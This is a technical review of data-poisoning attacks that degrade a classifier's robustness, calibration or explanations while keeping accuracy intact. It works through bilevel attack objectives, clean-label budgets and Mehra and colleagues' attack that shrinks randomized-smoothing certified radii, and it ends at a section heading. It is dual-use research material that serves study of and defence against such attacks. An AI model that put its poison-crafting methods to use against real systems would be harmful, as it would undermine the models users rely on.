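# Data poisoning that targets robustness, calibration and explanations instead of accuracy

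## Data poisoning and what accuracy measures

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a system that generates signatures for computer worms. Spam filters were another early target. Attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and filters trained on these emails began to flag legitimate mail as spam.

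Most research since then has judged attacks by the wrong predictions they cause. But people who use a model may also need to know how far an input can change before the prediction flips (robustness), whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten (calibration), or which parts of an input led to a decision (explanation). Poisoned data can damage each of these, sometimes with little effect on accuracy. Explaining how requires a fairly exact definition of accuracy.

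### From an input to a label

A classifier assigns each input $x$, such as a photograph, to one of $K$ classes. Developers train it on a set of inputs paired with labels $y$, called the training set. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, which penalizes disagreement between the outputs and the labels.

A model's success on its training data is weak evidence that it will work on new data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which neural networks reached zero error on training data with completely random labels, then failed on new data. Developers therefore hold back a test set that they don't use in training. They often also hold back a validation set for choosing settings during development.

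For each input the network computes $K$ numbers $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, one score per class. These are the logits. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit, $\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k z_k(x)$. To turn the scores into something that looks like probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The largest $p_k(x)$ is the model's confidence. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the model predicts the first class with about 84% confidence. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two largest logits are equal, so a small change to one of these inputs can determine which class the model predicts.

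Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test inputs that the model labels correctly. Over $N$ test pairs $(x_i, y_i)$,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i\}$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The logits enter this formula only through the question of which one is largest. Divide the three logits above by ten and the confidence drops from 84% to 39%, while the label, and with it the accuracy, stays put. Nor does the formula contain anything about inputs close to $x_i$, or about how the model reached its answer. Call any property of a model other than clean accuracy a secondary property; the ones that matter here are robustness, calibration and the content of explanations.

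### What poisoners usually want

In a test-time attack, or evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and slightly alters an input to the finished model until the model gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The attack doesn't change the model's parameters, so it affects only the prediction on that input. Poisoning does change the parameters, so it can affect predictions on inputs the attacker never touches. An attacker can also combine the two by poisoning a model to make it less robust, which makes later evasion attacks easier.

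Poisoning can mean adding, changing or removing examples. Removal has had little study, at least for language models. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that almost all the attacks studied insert or substitute text.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts attacks by three goals. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's overall error rate. A targeted attack makes the model mislabel particular inputs, such as one stop sign, without affecting the others. A backdoor attack adds behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, such as a sticker on the sign. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still separates indiscriminate attacks from targeted or backdoor attacks.

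According to NIST, ordinary monitoring of measures such as accuracy and precision usually reveals indiscriminate attacks, because they cause a large drop. Targeted and backdoor attacks already avoid that drop, but they still make the model mislabel some input the attacker has chosen. An attack on a secondary property such as calibration need not cause any wrong labels on the test set.

Surveys have begun to include this goal. Zhao and colleagues classify attacks by their impact, with separate categories for robustness, performance and fairness attacks. Their examples of robustness attacks include methods that make a network easier to fool while it performs normally on clean samples. Their scheme has no category for calibration or explanations. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists calibration among the properties that an attack on a model's general usefulness can reduce.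 It also mentions degrading confidence or calibration without changing labels as a subtler aim identified in recent work.

### The attacker's problem and the victim's

All these attacks share one mathematical form. Let $D$ be the clean training set and $\mathcal{T}(D)$ the collection of altered training sets that the attacker is able to produce. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{\tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D)} J(\tilde{\theta}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{\theta} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(\theta; \tilde{D})$$

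Data poisoning is a bilevel problem, with one optimization nested inside another. In the inner problem, the victim trains as usual on the altered data $\tilde{D}$, minimising the training loss $\mathcal{L}$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $\tilde{D}$ so that the resulting parameters $\tilde{\theta}$ score highly on the attacker's own objective $J$. The attacker never sets the parameters directly, so they have to predict how the altered data will affect training.

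That is hard to do well because, in principle, every trial change to the data requires a new round of training. Attackers usually approximate by estimating how a small change in the data would shift the trained parameters, then changing the data in the direction that raises $J$. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) finds the exact optimum for a fixed training run, but only for small linear models.

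The attacker can also be wrong about how the victim will train. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) optimised poisoned images against ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When the victim trained in the ordinary way, accuracy on the attacked class fell from about 93% to below 1%. When the victim instead trained on images with added random noise, a method meant to make models robust, the same poison lowered accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.4%, well within the variation between runs. A poisoning result therefore can't be assumed to hold for training methods on which it hasn't been tested.

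None of this depends on what $J$ is. Sosnin and colleagues write it as a function of the trained model and give the number of test errors as one example. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), attacks on overall accuracy and backdoor attacks likewise differ in the quantity the attacker optimises. To attack robustness, Mehra and colleagues use the average certified radius as $J$ and look for data that makes it small. The certified radius is a distance around an input within which the prediction provably holds. The same substitution works for the other secondary properties.

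| Attacker's goal | What the outer objective $J$ rewards |
|---|---|
| Lower overall accuracy | Errors on clean inputs |
| Mislabel one chosen input | The attacker's label on that input |
| Plant a backdoor | The attacker's label on inputs with the signal, and correct labels elsewhere |
| Weaken robustness | A smaller certified radius, or more errors under small disturbances |
| Damage calibration | A wider gap between confidence and the frequency of being right |
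| Distort explanations | A change in what the explanation highlights, for example in a saliency map, which scores each part of an input by its influence |

An objective of this kind does not keep accuracy intact by itself. If the attacker cares about accuracy, something in the problem has to protect it. The targeted attacks that Cinà and colleagues formalise do this by adding a second term, the loss on ordinary validation inputs, which the attacker keeps low while pursuing the chosen target. The objective of Mehra and colleagues has no such term. It contains the radius alone, and accuracy may fall along with it. It is useful, then, to reserve the name accuracy-preserving attack for one that damages a secondary property while satisfying

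$$\left|\mathrm{Acc}(\tilde{\theta}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\theta)\right| \leq \tau$$

for a stated tolerance $\tau$, where $\theta$ is the model that clean data would have produced. Whether an attack meets that condition is a matter of measurement, and a tolerance of one percentage point makes for a very different claim from a tolerance of ten.

### What the attacker controls

The bilevel problem assumes an attacker who changes only the data. Much of the literature uses "poisoning" more loosely. Fendley and colleagues complain that the term is underspecified because some researchers use it only for altering training data, while others include attackers who change the training procedure and hand over a finished model.

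In data poisoning in the strict sense, the attacker controls only training data. The victim gathers data from the web or from outside contributors, some of it tampered with, and uses it either to train a model from scratch or to fine-tune an existing one, which means continuing its training on new data. The victim controls the loss function, the settings and the computers.

An attacker may instead control the whole training process, typically because the victim has outsourced it. Cinà and colleagues point out that such an attacker has a particular reason to keep accuracy high, since the victim can test the delivered model on a private validation set and reject it if it performs badly. They argue that an indiscriminate attack must therefore harm the system in some way other than raising its error rate, and they cite "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer. The same reasoning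 applies to attacks on robustness, calibration and explanations, which an accuracy score does not measure.

An attacker can also act after training and alter only the data that people use to adjust or examine the finished model. Developers often correct a model's confidence with a separate labelled sample, and some explanation methods average the model's outputs over a sample of background data. Someone who controls either sample can influence the corrected confidence or the explanation without access to the training set. The standard taxonomies don't cover this kind of attack well. NIST lists six attacker capabilities: control of training data, of the model, of test inputs and of source code, limits on control over labels, and the ability to query the model. The list does not include control of calibration or background data.

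The attacker's access determines what an experiment can establish. Suppose a researcher writes a training loss that directly rewards misleading explanations and obtains an accurate model with misleading explanations. The result proves that such a model exists, but not that an attacker could get an honest victim to train it by slipping altered pictures into a dataset. The victim's loss contains no such reward, so the altered data alone would have to produce the effect. Results from attackers who run the training therefore cannot replace evidence of data poisoning in the strict sense. Tampering with background data leaves accuracy unchanged, but only because the parameters never change. Preserving accuracy this way is much easier than retraining a model to the same accuracy. The defences also differ, since inspecting a training set does not help if an outside trainer used a different one, or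 if the tampering happened in a file that nobody thought of as training data.

### Clean labels and the perturbation budget

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the inputs slightly and leaves their correct labels in place. Sometimes the attacker has no control over the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the label. Keeping the correct labels also helps the attacker hide, since a person who reviews the examples sees a picture of a ship labeled "ship". Cinà and colleagues explain that such small changes can still have an effect because, in a deep network, a tiny shift in the input can produce a large shift in the internal representation from which the network computes its answer.

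Sosnin and colleagues describe the attacker's allowance with three numbers. The attacker may modify at most $n$ training examples, and for each of them

$$\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|_\infty \leq \epsilon, \qquad \|\tilde{y}_i - y_i\| \leq \nu$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget for inputs, and $\nu$ limits the change to labels. Clean-label poisoning is the case $\nu = 0$, while setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives label flipping, in which only labels change. The subscript $\infty$ means that the limit applies to the largest change in any single coordinate.

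A typical budget for images is 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. On that scale the budget is about 0.031, so the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 8 steps, or roughly 3% of the range. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each) at once. Mehra and colleagues allow nearly the same budget on CIFAR-10, 0.03, and a larger one, 0.1, on MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits.

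The number of altered examples, $n$, deserves as much attention as $\epsilon$ but is easier to overlook. Clean-label attacks on the overall accuracy of deep networks have needed to alter a large fraction of the training set. Cinà and colleagues call this a very demanding assumption, because an attacker who contributes to a web-scraped or crowdsourced dataset will seldom control that much of it. The two limits can also trade off. For a simple one-dimensional linear classifier, Mehra and colleagues prove that altering a fraction $\alpha$ of a class by the full budget $\epsilon$ has the same effect as altering every example in it by $\alpha\epsilon$. In that setting, altering a quarter of the class with a budget of 8/255 does as much damage as altering all of it with 2/255.

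## Why equal accuracy leaves other properties free

Since accuracy depends only on which logit is largest at each test input, it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour open. Confidence also depends on how far apart the logits are, and robustness on the labels the model gives to inputs around the test points. The distance from $x$ to the nearest change of label is

$$r(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)\}$$

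and the disturbed input $x+\delta$ need not resemble anything in the test set. Many explanations, including the simplest saliency maps, use the gradient $\nabla_x z_k(x)$. This is the slope of a logit, or how quickly it changes as each part of the input changes. Two functions can have the same value at a point and very different slopes there.

### Three small examples

With two classes, the model's output depends only on the difference $z$ between the logits. The model predicts the positive class when $z$ is above zero, and its probability for that class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

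Suppose a binary classifier's logit $z$ is 1 for some group of inputs, so the model predicts the positive class with confidence 0.73. Tripling $z$ for every input raises that confidence to 0.95. Accuracy stays the same, because multiplying by three never changes the sign of $z$ and so never changes a predicted label. If the model is right on 73% of the inputs in this group, its confidence was correct before and is now 22 percentage points too high. If it is right on 95% of them, tripling has corrected its underconfidence.

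For robustness, suppose the inputs are single numbers, with negative examples at −2 and −1 and positive examples at 1 and 2. A model that predicts "positive" above a threshold labels all four correctly whether the threshold is 0 or 0.9. But moving the threshold from 0 to 0.9 leaves the positive example at 1 only 0.1 from the boundary, instead of 1. If an attacker can shift any input by 0.5, robust accuracy (the share of inputs still labelled correctly after the worst such shift) drops from 100% to 75%. The average distance to the boundary over all four points can hide this damage to the positive class, because it is 1.5 with either threshold: the negative examples gain the distance that the positive ones lose.

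In the last example, two features are always equal in the data, as when one measurement is stored in two columns. Let the model compute $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. At any data point $(t, t)$, the weights $(1, 0)$ give $z = t$, and the weights $(5, -4)$ give $z = 5t - 4t = t$. The two models therefore predict the same labels with the same confidence on all such data, and a larger test set of the same kind would not distinguish them. Their gradients are their weights, so a gradient explanation attributes the output to the first feature alone with $(1, 0)$, but shows two strong features with opposite effects with $(5, -4)$.

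The two models also differ in robustness. If an attacker can change each feature by at most $\epsilon$, then $z$ can move by at most $\epsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|)$. Reaching the boundary from $(t, t)$ takes a change of $|t|$ per feature with weights $(1, 0)$, but only $|t|/9$ with weights $(5, -4)$. In the second case, the attacker pushes the features in opposite directions, which creates an input that never occurs in the data.

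Measuring the test loss instead of accuracy would usually reveal the tripled logits, but it would not distinguish $(1, 0)$ from $(5, -4)$, because both give the same outputs on the data.

### How far the freedom extends

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of the last example in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume that the data lie on a $d$-dimensional surface inside a $D$-dimensional input space, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. This assumption is common for photographs, since most combinations of pixel values look like noise. For any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier that has the same outputs everywhere on the surface and a gradient explanation that differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$, once the values are suitably scaled. This is possible because the outputs on the surface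 determine only the slopes along it, leaving the slopes in the other $D - d$ directions free.

Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical bank that decides on loans using a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. Weights of 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000 now give the same decision for every applicant, but an explanation of the new model highlights income and taxes and barely shows gender. By the arithmetic of the two-feature example, a change about 1,400 times smaller can also flip the new model's decision, if someone can alter each feature separately.

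This freedom has limits. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the worst allowed disturbance is at least as harmful as none. The theorem also depends on the data being thin, because if the data filled a whole region of the input space, models with equal outputs throughout that region would also have equal slopes inside it.

Explanations based on logits can also change without affecting predictions, whatever the shape of the data. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. Labels, confidence and robustness stay the same at every possible input, while the logit gradients can become almost anything.

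### Models that differ only in their random seed

These arguments prove that equally accurate models with different properties exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues investigated whether it does in computer vision, medicine and language processing. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data.

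One of their simpler examples is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. Many pairs of values fit the counts equally well, and some of them predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural network model repeatedly, usually changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then stress-tested them with inputs chosen to probe behaviour that the held-out score does not measure.

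In one case they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Pixelation is a fixed corruption, not the worst-case disturbance that attackers exploit, so this is evidence about a milder kind of robustness.

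In another case, researchers pretrained BERT, a language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. Each of the 100 models produced scores that correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test compared sentences about "a man" or "a woman" with the same sentence about a doctor, a nurse or another worker. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models that matched human ratings about equally well relied on gender to very different degrees, a difference people hope an explanation will reveal.

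Two eye-disease classifiers, trained identically except for the random seed, had nearly the same calibration on images from the four camera types in their training data, but their calibration differed markedly on images from a fifth type.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that models with equivalent held-out scores can behave very differently in use, and that arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which behaviour a developer gets. They also argue that developers can add requirements to training without necessarily losing accuracy. A defender can therefore use the same freedom that an attacker might exploit.

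This study is good evidence that training can produce models with the same accuracy but different properties. No one attacked the models, though, so it can't show that an attacker can choose those properties by altering the data. Poisoning experiments also have to account for this variation. If robustness varies by several points between seeds, a drop of similar size after a single poisoned run is weak evidence that the poisoning caused it.

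### What later work has added

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) gave underspecification a formal measure, roughly the share of possible models that fit the training and validation data but disagree on data of a different kind. They produced differing models by adding a loss term that pushes the models' input gradients to be at right angles, rather than by relying on random seeds. In one test with questions about images, three models gave the same answers on most of the data while relying on different parts of the picture. The researchers concluded that validation scores on familiar data can't identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data unless the developer makes further assumptions.

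Differences between equally accurate models can be useful. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small tolerance of the best model's, typically 1–3%. An attack designed for one model in the set may fail against another, so an organisation under attack can switch models without retraining. But each additional model it releases reveals more about the training data.

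The seed still has a large effect in some recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training collection, but by 8.57 points on another collection. Gaps in error rate between demographic groups also varied. Increasing the training data from 460 to 960 hours and making it more varied reduced the seed's effect on those gaps but did not eliminate it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that which prompts get past a model's safety training depends more on the pretraining run than on the pretraining data.

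*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, uses simulations to show that variation between random seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. The same reasoning applies to comparing a clean model with a poisoned one.

### A strict meaning for "accuracy-preserving"

The earlier definition of an accuracy-preserving attack applies its tolerance $\tau$ only to overall accuracy. With ten classes of equal size, an attack can take ten points off the accuracy of one class and lower overall accuracy by only one point. A stricter condition applies the tolerance to every class $k$:

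$$\max_k \left|\mathrm{Acc}_k(\tilde{\theta}) - \mathrm{Acc}_k(\theta)\right| \leq \tau$$

If accuracy on each class stays within $\tau$, overall accuracy does too, but the reverse isn't true. The stricter per-class condition matters most for attacks aimed at a single class, like the attack on certified radius by Mehra and colleagues. It is also harder to verify, because each class has fewer test inputs. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a measured class accuracy of 90% has a standard error of almost one percentage point. Checking a one-point tolerance per class takes several training runs or a larger test set.

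How small $\tau$ should be is partly a matter of judgement, and researchers don't always judge consistently. One example concerns privacy, another secondary property, meaning how little a model reveals about its training data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) added eight mislabelled copies of a target image to CIFAR-10 training data. As a result, the share of training-set targets that an attacker correctly recognised as being in the set rose from 7% to 59%, with false alarms held at 0.1%.

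To save computation, the experiment attacked 250 images at once, and test accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. Tramèr and colleagues call this reduction minimal, but when a defence in the same paper lowers accuracy from 91% to 87%, they describe it as a 45% increase in the error rate. A single attack would presumably reduce accuracy less, but the measured four-point drop exceeds a tolerance of one or even three points.

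Some attacks are explicitly constrained to preserve accuracy. Anders and colleagues, for example, build manipulated networks by minimising a loss with one term that keeps the outputs close to the original model's and another that pulls the explanations towards a target. Where an attack has no such constraint, preserved accuracy is at best a by-product, and there is less reason to expect it on another dataset. Even with a constraint, preservation depends on how well the attacker predicts the way the victim will train.

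The strict claim is that, under a named training method, the poisoned model's accuracy on every class stays within a stated tolerance of the clean model's, after allowing for variation between seeds. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy supports the claim only for overall accuracy.

An attack by Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, does not fit this definition neatly because it can raise accuracy. They altered the CIFAR-10 training images within the usual budget of 8/255. Under adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs with worst-case changes within a fixed budget, clean accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1% while robust accuracy fell from 47.0% to 35.4%. Under ordinary training, the same images cut clean accuracy from 94.2% to 75.9%.

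With a tolerance of one point, this attack is not accuracy-preserving under either method. A one-sided condition, $\mathrm{Acc}(\tilde{\theta}) \geq \mathrm{Acc}(\theta) - \tau$, would admit the adversarial-training result and may suit someone who worries only about falling accuracy. The two-sided condition is better for claiming that accuracy stayed the same, since anyone with a clean model for comparison would notice a gain of six points as easily as a loss of six. Most victims have no clean model, so the poisoned data would look like good data to them.

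## Certified robustness: shrinking the radius of randomized smoothing

Attackers and defenders both need a way to measure robustness, but nobody knows how to compute the distance $r(x)$ to the nearest change of label efficiently for deep networks in general. Researchers can instead search for a nearby input with a different label. Finding one shows that $r(x)$ is small, but if the search fails, a better one may still succeed. Better searches have broken many defences that once looked strong.

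A certified radius avoids the problem because it is a provable lower bound on $r(x)$. The poisoning attack by Mehra and colleagues targets this radius and remains the most direct evidence that altered training data can weaken certified robustness.

### A vote over noisy copies

The most popular way to certify large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put into its standard form. It starts with any classifier $f$, adds random noise to the input many times, and lets $f$ label each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label with the most votes:

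$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel value changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Suppose that someone now shifts the input by $\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote can't change much. To find out how much, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst case. Among all the classifiers that give class A a share $p_A$ of the votes at $x$, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and the input moves straight towards it. After the shift, class A's share is

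$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.84) \approx 1$. Class A keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which holds whenever $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other classifier with the same vote at $x$ does at least as well, so the distance is safe for all of them. When there are more than two classes and the runner-up has a share $p_B$, the certified radius is

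$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is about 1.16 when the vote is 0.99 to 0.01, and about 0.42 when it is 0.80 to 0.20. The predicted label is the same in both cases, so an attacker who shifts the vote from the first split to the second removes almost two-thirds of the radius without causing an error.

These radii are straight-line distances, as the subscript 2 indicates, whereas the poisoning budgets limit the change to each value separately. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one value across its full range, or about 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

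Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on $p_A$ with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and a radius; otherwise it abstains. Even when all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound stays below 1, so the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. Mehra and colleagues use the same settings.

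Papers in this literature commonly use two metrics to summarize results on a test set. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of the certified radii, with every misclassified input counted as zero. The approximate certified accuracy (ACA) at a distance $r$ is the share of test inputs that the procedure labels correctly and certifies to at least that distance. "Approximate" refers to the small chance that an estimate is wrong. Mehra and colleagues report ACA at distance zero, which is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier with abstentions counted as errors.

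### Training a network for the vote

A network trained only on clean photographs often mislabels noisy ones, so smoothing it gives poor results. The victims in these experiments therefore use training methods meant to produce a large certified radius. The simplest is Gaussian augmentation, which adds to the training images the same kind of noise that the smoothed classifier later adds to its inputs.

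Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, instead train the network to enlarge the radius directly. They begin by splitting the certified error at a distance $\epsilon$ into two parts:

$$\mathbf{1}\{r < \epsilon\} = \mathbf{1}\{g(x) \neq y\} + \mathbf{1}\{g(x) = y,\; r < \epsilon\}$$

An input fails if the classifier mislabels it or labels it correctly but with too small a radius, where $r$ is again zero for a wrong label. MACER's loss has one term for each kind of failure. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$, MACER achieved an ACR of 0.556, compared with 0.416 for Gaussian augmentation.

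The last method, SmoothAdv, from Salman, Yang and colleagues' *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), combines smoothing with adversarial training. For each training image, it searches for a nearby image that the smoothed classifier handles badly, then trains the network on noisy copies of that image. The search attacks the average output over the noisy copies, rather than looking for one disturbance that fools the unsmoothed network despite the noise. On ImageNet, the paper's best classifier was provably right on 56% of test images under any disturbance of length up to about 0.5, compared with the previous best of 49%.

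### Turning the radius into a target

Poison designed to cause errors under ordinary training had almost no effect on victims who trained with noise. Mehra and colleagues therefore put the victim's own robust training method into the inner problem and the certified radius into the outer one. In simplified form, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D)} \; \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y) \in V} \tilde{r}(x, y; \tilde{\theta}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{\theta} \in \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}(\theta; \tilde{D})$$

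where $V$ is a set of about 500 held-out images from one class, the target class, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}$ is the loss of the training method that the attacker expects the victim to use.

Attackers need to know how a slight change in the network would change the radius, but the real radius depends on how many noisy copies of an input vote for each class. A tiny change in the network usually doesn't change the count, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Mehra and colleagues make the problem solvable by replacing each vote with the network's softmax probabilities, which change smoothly, and averaging those. The resulting soft radius, $\tilde{r}$, has the same formula as the real one, with average probabilities in place of vote shares. As the logits are scaled up, the probabilities approach 0 and 1 and the soft radius approaches the real one.

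Zhai and colleagues introduced this soft radius for MACER to help developers enlarge the certified radius, whereas the attack uses it to shrink that radius. The attackers need the soft radius only while designing the poison. They then measure the damage with the ordinary vote.

A poison tuned to one trained network might fail on another trained from a different random seed, so the attackers restart the inner network several times while they optimise the data. All the alterations are clean-label.

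### The linear case

Mehra and colleagues solve a simple version exactly. Each input is a single number, the two classes have the same number of training examples, and the classifier puts its threshold $t$ halfway between the class averages. The attacker targets the lower class and may move each training example in that class by at most $\epsilon$.

For this classifier the certified radius of a correctly labelled input is just its distance to the threshold. The target class therefore has an ACR of

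$$f(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t} (t - x)\,P_-(x)\,dx$$

where $P_-$ is the distribution of the class. The slope of $f$ at $t$ is the share of the class below the threshold, in other words the accuracy on that class. It is never negative, so the attacker wants the threshold as low as possible. The best attack moves every training example of the target class down by $\epsilon$, away from the other class. The class average falls by $\epsilon$ and the threshold by $\epsilon/2$, closer to the untouched test inputs.

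None of the poisoned examples looks suspicious in this setting. Each has its correct label and lies further from the other class than before, which makes it look like an easier example. (If $\epsilon$ is larger than the distance between the class averages, there is also a cruder solution: push the target class past the other one so that the classifier learns the two in reverse.)

An example with two features lets the researchers check their numerical method against an exact answer. The classes are round Gaussian clouds centred at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The boundary runs halfway between the centres, 0.4243 from each. With a budget of 0.1 per feature, the attacker can shift one cloud diagonally by 0.1414, and the boundary follows by half of that, 0.0707. The distance from the target class's true centre to the boundary falls to 0.3536. (Mehra and colleagues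 print 0.3546, apparently a slip.)

In numerical tests with a noise level of 0.25, the attack reduced ACR from 0.4047 to 0.3585 and accuracy from 90% to 88%. With noise levels of 0.5 and 0.75, ACR fell from about 0.41 to between 0.354 and 0.359, and accuracy from 90% to 87.6%. The measured ACR losses are somewhat smaller than 0.0707, partly because that figure is the change at the centre of the cloud. ACR counts misclassified points as zero, and by the integral above it should fall from 0.435 to 0.371, a loss of 0.064.

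By the same geometry, accuracy on the class that the attacker didn't target should rise from 92.1% to 95.1% as the boundary moves away from it, while accuracy on the target class falls from 92.1% to 88.1%. Overall accuracy would drop by about half a point. A check for drops of more than one point would therefore miss this attack if it used overall accuracy, but would detect it if applied to each class.

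### Results on images

In the main experiments, the attackers altered every training image in one of the ten classes, about a tenth of the training set, and left the rest unchanged. They then trained new networks on the poisoned data and certified 500 randomly chosen test images of the target class.

The largest losses were on CIFAR-10. When the attackers targeted the ship class and the victim used Gaussian augmentation with $\sigma = 0.25$, ACR fell from 0.521 to 0.059 and ACA from 85.76% to 26.84%. The attack did less damage on MNIST, where ACR fell from 0.896 to 0.672 and ACA from 99.16% to 93.21% with digit 8 as the target and SmoothAdv as the training method.

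The CIFAR-10 budget allows each value to change by up to 0.03. Changing all 3,072 values by that much moves an image a straight-line distance of 1.66, three times the clean model's average radius for ships. In the linear picture, shifting a whole class that far could move the boundary by up to 0.83, so the observed 0.46 drop in radius is within the theoretical limit, provided the changes all push in a consistent direction.

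The effect is also much larger than the variation between training runs. For digit 8 with Gaussian augmentation and $\sigma = 0.5$, ACR over three random starting points fell from 1.48 (standard deviation 0.02) to 0.73 (standard deviation 0.10). Mehra and colleagues repeated the attack on each of the ten classes in both datasets, training five networks each time, and the targeted class's ACR fell in every case.

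Attackers may not know which network or training method the victim will use. Poison optimised against a 20-layer network also reduced the ship class's certified radius in similar networks with 56 and 110 layers, also trained with Gaussian augmentation. Poison designed for one of the robust training methods also worked against the others. These results make the attack more realistic, though every victim still used a method that aims at the same certified radius.

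Control of a whole class is a strong assumption. In a smaller experiment, the researchers altered 500 bird images, 1% of CIFAR-10, to reduce the radius of a single test image. They chose the training images closest to the target and allowed a larger perturbation budget of 0.06. Across five targets, each tested on three networks, the average radius fell from 0.63 to 0.26. This shows that an attacker can reduce the radius of chosen inputs by altering far fewer images, but five targets from one class are a small sample.

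### How much of the loss is lost accuracy

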